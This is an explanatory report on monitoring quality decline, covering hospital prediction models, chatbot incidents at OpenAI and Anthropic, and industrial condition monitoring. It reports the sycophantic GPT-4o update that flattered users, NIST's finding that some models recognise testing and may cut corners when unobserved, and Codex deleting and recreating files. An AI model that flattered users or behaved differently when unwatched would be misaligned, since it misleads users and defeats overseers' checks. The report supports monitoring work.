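3. **Deploy.** The hospital collects a batch of new patients of the same size and calculates the highest disagreement rate in the same way. It raises an alert if the rate is above a chosen limit, such as the value that 95% of the calibration batches stayed below.

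Suppose the limit for batches of 50 patients is 20%, or 10 patients. If the highest disagreement in a new batch is 13 patients, or 26%, D3M raises an alert. The hospital doesn't need to know these patients' outcomes or keep the training data, which may be confidential.

D3M partly measures the same thing as the confidence check. It draws each alternative answer at random according to its probability, so a patient with a 50% risk produces disagreement about half the time, even if all the plausible scores are the same. If both indicators move, a hospital should not treat them as independent signs of decline.

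If new patients resemble the calibration patients, the false alarm rate is about 5% by design, so a hospital that checked one model every week would get two or three false alarms a year. For populations that have changed, Nguyen and colleagues prove results about an idealised version of the method, which searches all models with low error on the original population for the one that disagrees most. Given enough data, this version rarely raises an alert if the change in patients does not increase disagreement, and it detects increases in disagreement except in some special cases. The practical version samples alternative models instead of searching all of them, so the proofs apply to it only approximately.

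The proofs assume that there is no concept drift. On that assumption, if the deployed model's error rate rises, some low-error model must disagree with it more often than before, because the true rule is itself such a model. (This also assumes that the type of model in use can represent the true rule.)

The argument in the other direction, that more disagreement means more errors, has a gap. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the original error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much any event's probability can differ between the two populations. Disagreement between two given models is such an event, so its rate can't rise by more than κ. If κ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the proof requires a rise of 30 percentage points when at most 10 are possible. An alert therefore suggests that the training data don't determine the answers for the new patients, but it doesn't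 prove that the model is making more errors.

The experiments better show how the method works in practice. The table shows how often D3M and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected a known decline on two medical datasets, one from heart disease patients at different hospitals and the other from images of lymph node tissue. The permitted false alarm rate was 10%.

| Samples in batch | Heart disease: D3M | Heart disease: Detectron | Lymph nodes: D3M | Lymph nodes: Detectron |
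|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 99% | 96% |

D3M did well on the tissue images but was erratic on the heart data, where its detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron was often better, but it needs the training data and has to retrain a model during monitoring, which is harder for a hospital to arrange.

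Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records from internal medicine wards, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alerts. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients from outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods they compared. This second test was fairly easy because a simple check on age would also have found the problem. The first test better shows whether D3M avoids unnecessary alarms, because the changes over time were harmless. Neither test included a known case of concept drift.

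### Evidence from hospital records

The Toronto study is a more realistic test of whether label-free checks find harmful changes. Subasri and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients from 2010 to 2020 to simulate a model that predicted death within two weeks. They compared the model's outputs for earlier and later patients using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two samples differ.

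The check found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, although this sounds like an obvious risk for a model that uses laboratory results. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered D-dimer tests and BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure. After the D-dimer change, the AUC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. An average over all patients can hide losses this large, so hospitals also need to check performance by type of patient.

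Detection also depended on the time window. The check found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with a rolling 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Updating the model whenever the check found a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. However, for a model that predicts death within two weeks, a label-free check can save only about two weeks of waiting for outcomes. It would save more time for outcomes that take months or years.

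Subasri and colleagues worked with past records, so no hospital had to decide what to do about an alert. Evidence from live use is scarce. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources that presented a method or tool for monitoring machine learning in any industry. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also found few reports on monitoring systems for clinical AI in actual operation.

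### What medical-device rules require

British law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their medical devices, including AI software, after sale. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, regulations from 2024 strengthened this duty. Each manufacturer must run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk, monitor performance and analyse feedback throughout the device's life. Manufacturers also have the main formal responsibility in the European Union.

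British hospitals must keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The inventory lists the supplier, the product, the current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the software and began to use that version. The College recommends also including other AI devices. It tells hospitals to report incidents that harmed or nearly harmed a patient to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whether or not the supplier gets involved.

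In professional guidance that is not law, the College advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring. The department should audit the AI's results against a reference such as pathology findings, watch for changes in its patient population and be especially alert after any update. Each hospital decides how often to audit, how many cases to sample and what thresholds to use. Some of this monitoring has to be done locally because an AI supplier may not know that a hospital has upgraded its mammography system or changed which blood tests it orders.

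## Chatbots and other general-purpose AI services: noticing that quality has fallen

Hospital staff usually find out later whether a model that predicts one outcome was right, but a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers questions about almost anything, and for most answers nobody records whether they were correct. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that runs the chatbot can change the model, its standing instructions or its servers at any time, often without telling users.

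OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of periods when users complained that the companies' services had got worse. Where the companies found a cause, their routine tests had usually missed it, and users' reports did much to expose it. The accounts are unusually detailed, but the companies chose what to disclose.

### Which changes resemble ageing

Under HSE's broad definition of ageing for industrial plant, any lasting loss of quality in a chatbot counts as ageing, because the service becomes less fit for its task while people are using it. But only gradual losses have a P-F interval in which to act.

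| Change | Course | Resembles wear? |
|---|---|---|
| A long session fills with earlier text | Gradual, within one session | Yes, and a new session resets it |
| Users bring harder tasks or attach more tools | Usually gradual | Yes in its effect, though the model stays the same |
| Serving software leaks memory | Gradual, until a restart | Yes |
| The company updates the model or its instructions | Sudden | No |
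| New server software or settings contain a fault | Sudden, though it may spread in steps | No |

Long sessions are the clearest case of wear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has nearly filled the window, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that performance fell in the Codex team's tests as the number of compactions in a session rose. That number is therefore an indicator that any user can easily watch, much like running time on the Patriot. Codex now displays a warning advising users to start a new conversation when possible.

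The team also saw users connecting more external tools to Codex over time. In its tests, Codex performed better with simpler set-ups, so some users could get worse results without any change to the model.

A fault in an update does not develop gradually, as a crack does, so there is no early sign to find. The company can still get some warning before the fault reaches everyone by releasing the update to a small group of users first, but only if it measures something there that the fault would affect.

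### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or sensible answers. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

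OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks showed before it released the update. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' unease and released the update.

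The user trial was a weak check on this failure. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge its trials. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and then do well in a trial based on the same kind of ratings. This is another example of Goodhart's law. A larger trial would only have made the same misleading result more statistically certain.

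A test for sycophancy would have been more useful. A tester could ask factual questions twice, once after stating a mistaken belief, and count how often the answer changes to fit the belief. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results looked good.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from usage data and user feedback, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem quickly because everyone had received the same change and many noticed the same symptom.

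### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that degraded Claude later that year, because they affected few requests at first and produced different symptoms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the systems that serve the models:

- A routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
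- New code for selecting tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most probable token could then drop out of consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, affecting about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4 |
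| 25–26 August | The other two faults begin |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share the load sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and begins to withdraw the token-selection code |
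| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws that code from another model, Opus 3, after user reports |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August because the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the jump to a change they had made that day. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public notice of the incident, marked the problem as resolved on 17 September.

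The share of requests affected understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Later requests in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Misrouting also varied by cloud provider. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer testing Claude through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault.

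Anthropic's own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be correct. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Averaging over all servers makes a small fault extremely hard to detect. Suppose a sound server answers 80% of test questions correctly and a misconfigured one answers 60% correctly. The table shows how many questions a company would need to ask before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes different questions each time.

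| Where the test runs | Fall in average score (percentage points) | Questions needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| All servers, 0.8% of requests affected | 0.16 | About 980,000 |
| All servers, 16% of requests affected | 3.2 | About 2,600 |
| Only the misconfigured servers | 20 | About 80 |

Asking the same questions both times would reduce these numbers, but testing each group of servers separately would help far more. The routing fault existed for 24 days before the 29 August change spread it, which was plenty of time for such a test to find it. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and that it had developed tests that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones.

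### Complaints about coding tools, 2025 and 2026

The Codex team began a similar search in October 2025, after a rise in public complaints that it could not explain from its own use of the tool or its main product figures. Tibo describes a collection of small problems, along with changes in how people used the tool, but no single large fault. The team tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that gave slightly worse results. Another fault could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

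The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that handled it. It also built statistical models of how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. Retention is a crude measure of quality, since people leave for many reasons, but it gave some support to the hardware tests.

In spring 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one of these changes, made on 4 March, lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company considered this acceptable but users did not, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The indicator had detected the drop in quality, but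 the threshold for an acceptable drop was wrong.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a fault that looked like ageing to users. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it become forgetful and repetitive. A test that always starts a fresh session could not have detected this fault. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

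In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation. One of them showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different versions of Claude Code from the public, so their experience was a poor guide to what users were experiencing. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

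InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions the model takes using other software). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted towards editing code without studying it first. This kind of indicator is promising because it comes from real work and nobody has to judge whether the final code is correct. But a model may also read less because it has become more efficient or its tasks have become easier, so the shift is a reason to check quality but does not measure it.

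Such incidents still occur. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a potential problem with that model but initially gave no cause.

### Has the service changed, or have its users?

Early attempts to measure a decline led to a dispute over what the tests measured. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found large differences on several tasks. Many readers took this as proof that the service had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests had partly measured changes in style. In one test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime, but every number in the original set was prime, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score 0%, even if neither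 could recognise a prime. In another, code counted as usable only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running.

The objection is right about ability. However, a change in style can still break a customer's software if it expects answers in a fixed format. Operators therefore need to test both ability and style, and score them separately.

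People's standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can prefer one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and, for a given pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share was higher in 2024 than in 2023.

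Chen and colleagues explain this by assuming that a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the voter's personal standard. A rising standard then produces more rejections even when the answers are no worse. Votes on which answer was better don't depend on that standard in the same way, and the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The researchers controlled for the language, type and difficulty of the questions, but the data did not include the questions, so some of the increase in harshness could come from people asking harder questions. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

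An operator can correct for the rise by using unchanged models as a reference. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If the share of bad ratings for a service rises by 6 points in four months, and the share for an unchanged reference model rises by 5, only about 1 point needs an explanation specific to the service. The reference model should run on separate servers that engineers know to be sound, because a fault in shared servers would lower the quality of both the service and the reference model, and the comparison would hide it.

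### Five candidate indicators

For a sudden fault, lead time is best counted up to when the fault spreads widely or hurts someone, because there is often nothing to detect before it begins. The times in the table are rough judgements based on the incidents above, since nobody appears to have measured them systematically. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mainly from vendors' claims and other material outside academic journals.

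| Indicator | Likely time to a warning | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, rerun daily | About a day for a large fault, or before release if run then | Servers, session lengths and tasks outside the test |
| Automated grading of sampled conversations | Hours to days | Faults that the grader shares or rewards |
| User complaints | Days if everyone is affected, weeks if few are | Changes that people enjoy or don't notice |
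| Retry and override rates | Hours to days | Wrong answers that people accept |
| Near misses | Possibly before any harm | Dangers that nobody has defined in advance |

The main advantage of a fixed test set is that its results are comparable from day to day. But a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year, so an operator may want to wait for a second low score before acting. The set also becomes less useful if the model's developers train on its questions, or if the model already answers nearly all of them correctly. Users' tasks may also become less like those in the set over time.

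Automated grading, in which another language model scores a sample of real conversations, covers the tasks people actually bring to the service. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 conversations a day, wrongly flags 5% of the good ones and catches half of the bad ones. With no fault, it flags about 50. If a fault spoils 0.8% of conversations, it flags about 54, which is well within normal daily variation. If the fault spoils 16%, it flags about 122, which is a clear increase. The grader also has to stay the same, because updating it can make the service appear to decline. If the grader favours agreeable answers, as people tend to, it could give a sycophantic model high marks.

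User complaints led Anthropic to the faults of 2025, and they can reveal problems no one has thought to test for. They are much more useful when each includes the software version and server involved, as with Codex's improved feedback command. But complaints are a poor way to detect flattery by a chatbot, because the users it affects may like it.

A retry occurs when a user asks for another answer, and an override when a user rejects or undoes what the AI did. Both are easy to count in a coding tool. As with complaints, a confident wrong answer may produce neither. Rates can also rise because new users are experimenting or experienced ones have become more demanding, so comparing them with rates for an unchanged version helps here too.

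Near misses can give the earliest warning when a specific danger has a recognisable precursor. Tibo reports that when Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This usually works, but an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. The team could count these deletions before any user lost work. Naveed and colleagues point out that an AI agent's final answer can hide repeated loops, unnecessary actions or an unsafe method of reaching a correct result, so the operator needs a record of the intermediate steps. Counting near misses does not detect dangers that have no recognisable precursor.

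### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the difficulties practitioners have with this kind of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4). The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops by topic, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. NIST invited the experts to the two smaller workshops and worked from notes, not recordings, so the findings show what practitioners find difficult but not how common each difficulty is.

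Participants asked how to establish a baseline, the normal level of performance against which to judge a change, and stressed the need for thresholds at which a deviation would trigger action. In the Claude incident, Anthropic initially could not tell a real increase in complaints from ordinary variation because its baseline was unclear. Participants also reported that ground truth (reliable correct answers) is scarce, as it is in hospitals, and that drift is hard to detect.

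Some participants named Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Codex is a likely example. OpenAI closely monitored response delays, which had improved, but users reported that tasks were taking much longer. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The delay for each response was easy to measure, but users cared about the time to finish the whole task.

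Rao and colleagues also report that some models have recognised when someone was testing them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. This is a particular problem for fixed test sets. A general decline will still lower the score of a model that always does somewhat better on tests, but the score can stay the same if the model starts to cut corners only when it judges that nobody is checking. Using test questions that look like ordinary requests and grading a sample of real conversations both reduce the problem, although a model may also behave differently if it suspects that its conversations are being monitored.

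The workshops gave more attention to how people interact with AI than the published papers did. Participants asked how to monitor sycophancy and warned that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy users. NIST's *New Report*, a summary released on 9 March 2026, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. The right frequency depends on the failure, because a daily test would be too slow for a fault that can delete files within minutes and more frequent than necessary for a slow shift in what users ask.

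### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a system for monitoring them after sale, in proportion to the risks. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout each product's life so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not prescribe particular indicators or thresholds.

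According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk rules. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028. The monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will start on the same dates.

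The amendment also removes the requirement that providers follow a European Commission template when they write their monitoring plans (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers can therefore choose indicators that suit their products, but their plans may be harder to compare.

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act unless it has a high-risk use, so Article 72 would not have required OpenAI to monitor GPT-4o for flattery. The amendment did not delay the separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such services. These rules include transparency and reporting duties, and providers of the largest models must also deal with systemic risks.

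## Choosing and testing a set of indicators, step by step

Operators tend to monitor whatever data they already collect, but it is better to start from the failures they want to prevent. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2018), an international standard that engineers usually call ISO 17359, works in roughly this order. It goes from costs and benefits to the equipment and its failure modes, then to monitoring methods, alert criteria, maintenance and review. ISO confirmed this edition in October 2023. It is a standard for machines, but most of its logic also applies to software. A workable procedure has seven steps:

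1. List the failure modes that matter.
2. For each one, ask what changes physically or statistically before the failure.
3. List ways to measure that change.
4. Compare each measurement's lead time with the time needed to respond.
5. Set thresholds from the costs of misses and false alarms.
6. Give every alert an owner and an action.
7. Monitor the monitoring.

### From failure modes to measurements

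An average industrial site has 5,000 to 10,000 failure modes, according to Reliabilityweb's *Maintenance Management*, so the operator must first decide which equipment matters most. ISO's 2003 edition suggests ranking machines by factors such as safety, the cost of downtime and how often they fail. Engineers then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each machine can fail and which symptoms would reveal each fault.

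For example, a pump that circulates cooling water around a chemical reactor can have a worn bearing, a leaking seal or a burnt-out motor. A worn bearing sheds metal particles into the oil, then vibrates more and finally heats up, so the candidate measurements for bearing wear are particles in the oil, vibration and temperature. An electrical fault in the motor needs its own row in the analysis.

Many failure modes have no useful symptom. Reliabilityweb reports that condition monitoring is often technically feasible for no more than 20% of failure modes, and worth its cost in fewer than half of those. These figures come from consulting experience, so they are only a rough guide. For failure modes without a measurable symptom, ISO's alternatives are to replace parts preventively, repair them after they fail or change the design. The operator should keep these failure modes on the list, because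 healthy readings can otherwise give the impression that every failure mode is being monitored.

ISO considers repeatable readings more important than accurate ones for tracking a trend. A sensor that always reads 5% too high will still show a rise in vibration. But if a technician moves the sensor, or takes one reading with the machine at full speed and the next at half speed, the trend may be false.

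### Lead time and response time

Suppose vibration (indicator A) gives 10 days' warning of 90% of the pump's bearing failures, and particles in the oil (indicator B) give 90 days' warning of 50% of them. Replacing the bearing takes 30 days, most of it spent waiting for the manufacturer to supply a new one.

| Out of 100 bearing failures | A: vibration | B: oil particles |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 90 | 50 |
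| Prevented if repair takes 30 days | 0 | 50 |
| Prevented if repair takes 7 days | 90 | 50 |

A detects far more failures but prevents none, because every warning comes 20 days too late. If the operator keeps a spare bearing on site and cuts the repair time to seven days, A prevents 90 failures. Buying the spare would therefore prevent more failures than any improvement in A's detection rate.

The operator also has to allow for the time between readings. A 30-day repair means testing the oil at least every 60 days, and a seven-day repair means measuring the vibration at least every three days. Reliabilityweb's rule of thumb is to check at half the P-F interval. That works for the oil, but checking vibration every five days could leave only five days for a seven-day repair. Elsewhere, Reliabilityweb lists a long enough remaining interval as one of four tests for whether inspection is feasible.

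Repair is only one possible response to a warning. Reliabilityweb describes a pump that feeds a tank with a reserve of 2.5 hours of water. The pump's bearing takes four hours to replace. A warning can't save the bearing, but it lets the operators fill the tank first, which gives them five hours of water, enough to cover the replacement. In the reactor example, 10 days is plenty of time for an orderly shutdown. A is therefore useful for preventing an accident even when its warning comes too late to prevent lost production.

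This is a good reason to use both indicators. With a 30-day repair, B allows a planned replacement in 50 cases. If the two indicators miss failures independently, A gives enough warning for a safe shutdown in 45 of the other 50, and five failures occur without warning. If B also misses every failure that A misses, 10 failures occur without warning.

### Thresholds from costs

An alert is worth acting on if the expected saving is larger than the expected waste. Let p be the probability that the machine really is failing, given the reading. Let S be the amount saved by acting on a correct warning and W the amount wasted by acting on a false one. The operator should act when

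p × S > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + S).

If a needless bearing replacement wastes £5,000 and a timely one saves £200,000, the operator should act whenever p is above 5 / 205, or about 2.4%. Acting on borderline warnings would therefore be worthwhile even if 97 in 100 of them were false.

Estimating p is hard, partly because it depends on the base rate of failure, as with hard disks. Counting the errors at several thresholds and adding up their costs is often easier. The table uses invented figures for a group of pumps with 20 bearing failures a year and a cost of £5,000 per false alarm.

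| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Yearly cost if a miss costs £200,000 | Yearly cost if a miss costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 120 | £800,000 | £620,000 |
| Medium | 4 | 30 | £950,000 | £230,000 |
| High | 10 | 5 | £2,025,000 | £225,000 |

The sensor and its readings are the same in both cost columns, but the cheapest threshold is the lowest one in the first column and the highest one in the second. Two sites with identical pumps can therefore both be right to use different thresholds.

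The table leaves out some effects of false alarms. Staff who have investigated 120 of them may respond slowly to a real one, and Reliabilityweb warns that overhauls can introduce faults into machines that were running well. CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, sets a target that alerts should lead to maintenance work no more than once every 50 flight hours after a new system has settled in. But the regulator cautions against setting thresholds so high, out of worry about false alerts, that the system misses developing failures.

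If a failure could kill someone, the formula requires a monetary value for a life, which many operators won't want to set. They can instead choose the highest miss rate they would accept and find the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. If that threshold still produces more alarms than staff can handle, the operator needs a better indicator or a safer design.

### Owners, actions and dead sensors

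Every alert needs a named person who has a deadline and the authority to stop the machine. The person whose work an indicator measures should not set its threshold, as in HSE's method for process safety indicators. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), European guidance on large helicopters, asks manufacturers to provide instructions identifying the part, the priority and the next step for each vibration alert.

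The deadline follows from the lead time. If staff measure the pump's vibration every three days and a repair takes seven, the two together may use up all 10 days of lead time, so staff have to start work on the day of the alert. Measuring every day would leave them two days to decide.

A sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. If it fails on average once in five years and technicians test it once a year, it will be out of action about 9% of the time. An indicator that detects 90% of failures when the sensor works would then detect only about 82%. Monthly tests would cut the time out of action to less than 1%. Technicians can test the sensor by feeding in a known signal, and software can raise an alert when readings are missing or suspiciously constant.

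EASA tells manufacturers to consider how serious an undetected loss of monitoring would be. Other inspections count as a backup only if they are fully independent of the vibration system. The CAA recommends that operators go no more than 25 hours without successfully downloading and assessing the vibration data, or 10 hours for a part under close watch. It notes that some fatigue failures may be detectable only a few hours ahead. For those, even 10 hours is too long, so the operator needs more frequent readings or another safeguard.

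### The same steps for an AI classifier

Suppose a hospital uses an AI classifier to sort chest X-rays into urgent and routine, so that doctors can read the urgent ones first. The doctors read every image within two days. The failure that matters is marking an urgent image as routine, which makes a sick patient wait.

| Step | Answer for the classifier | Is there a good equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
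| 1. Failure modes | New scanner settings, different patients, a new disease, a faulty update | Partly: the list is much less settled than for a pump |
| 2. Change before failure | Image contrast or patients' ages may shift | Often not: concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, and a faulty update has no early stage |
| 3. Measurements | Share marked urgent, image statistics, confidence, disagreement with doctors | Yes |
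| 4. Lead time and response time | Patients affected before staff switch the classifier off | Only for response time: a sudden fault has no P-F interval |
| 5. Threshold | Delays to urgent patients against needless switch-offs | Yes, though the cost of a delay is hard to estimate |
| 6. Owner and action | A senior radiologist switches it off | Yes, but only the supplier may be able to repair it |
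| 7. Monitoring the monitoring | Run images with known answers through the system every day | Yes |

Fast responses partly make up for the missing P-F interval. The pump needs a new bearing, but staff can within minutes go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, so a warning that comes after the fault begins can still prevent most of the harm. Retraining or replacing the classifier may take months, and the hospital needs enough doctors to manage without it for that long.

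The best indicator for this classifier may be a lagging one, the number of its answers that doctors' findings contradict. Suppose the classifier normally marks 40 of 400 images a day as urgent, and a scanner upgrade cuts this to 28. A count that low would occur by chance about one day in 40, so staff might reasonably wait. Over a week the count would be 196 instead of 280, which is far outside normal variation. But if the missing 12 a day are all urgent cases, 84 patients would have been put in the wrong queue by then. Doctors would find the first of these errors within two days just by reading the images, as long as someone compares their findings with the classifier's answers.

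### Five ways to validate an indicator

Each validation method answers a different question, and none of them measures lead time, misses and false alarms all at once under normal conditions.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Equivalent for an AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated ageing | Which signs appear first as damage grows | Lead time under normal loads | None: heavy use does not wear out a model |
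| Seeded faults | Whether the indicator responds to a known fault | Whether real faults start and grow in the same way | Good: alter the contrast of test images |
| Past failures | Whether it would have warned of real failures | Performance on new failures, if engineers tuned it on the same records | Good: replay old records |
| Dismantling removed parts | Whether there was damage behind a warning | When the part would have failed | Partial: experts can check the answers, but a model has no visible wear |
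| Silent running | False alarms in normal use | Misses, unless failures occur | Good: run it unseen beside the existing process |

Dempsey and Brandon (2013), in *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests*, describe a plan by NASA and the US Army to combine several methods. The work started with vibration records from Apache helicopters with pitted gears and engineers' reports from dismantling the gearboxes. The original gears did not fit the test rig, so the helicopter's manufacturer designed a substitute with the same material and contact stress. It was meant to pit within 100 hours without breaking at the root of a tooth. NASA and the Army planned to run 46 pairs of gears under four sets of conditions, using the same recording equipment as on the helicopter and stopping regularly to photograph the teeth.

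Although the title refers to seeded faults, the team used heavy loads to start the damage instead of cutting flaws into the gears, which makes the tests closer to accelerated ageing. The US Army's handbook uses "seeded fault" for both methods. Readers of any validation report should check which one the engineers used, because a test on a gear with a cut flaw can't be used to measure how long natural damage takes to appear.

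The team matched the rig closely to the helicopter because an earlier study of cooler bearings on Black Hawk helicopters had found that an indicator responded differently to damage on the aircraft than on a test stand. For the same reason, they also measured how vibration travels through the gearbox casing to the sensor.

Dismantling is most informative if it includes parts that raised no alert, because examining only the parts that did reveals false alarms but not misses. The CAA wants operators to report parts they remove because of in-service failures linked to vibration alerts, and to include the data. It also wants the system's designer to investigate and report back.

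In silent running, the indicator records its alerts but nobody acts on them. If 100 pumps run for three months without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1% per pump per month. But staff can't ignore a reading that suggests immediate danger, so someone outside the trial should see any value above an agreed limit. In the CAA's "controlled service introduction", by contrast, operators use the new system while its designers adjust the thresholds and count its errors.

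An indicator needs more evidence if it will replace an existing safeguard than if it will supplement one. EASA can approve a supplementary system with little or no data from service or dedicated tests. But if a manufacturer wants to rely on the system for airworthiness, for example to extend an inspection interval from 10 flight hours to 100, EASA expects direct evidence from tests or service. This is sensible because replacing a working safeguard with a poor indicator does more harm than adding a poor indicator, which mostly wastes time.

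### Resnikoff's conundrum

The mathematician Howard Resnikoff pointed out in 1978 that planners most want data on critical failures, but that such data exist only if maintenance has already failed. Critical failures can kill people, so no organisation can accept them in order to get better data, and planners have to design the maintenance programme without the evidence that would best test it. Reliabilityweb, which quotes Resnikoff, adds that minor failures produce plenty of data because operators let them happen, but that preventing them is rarely worth much.

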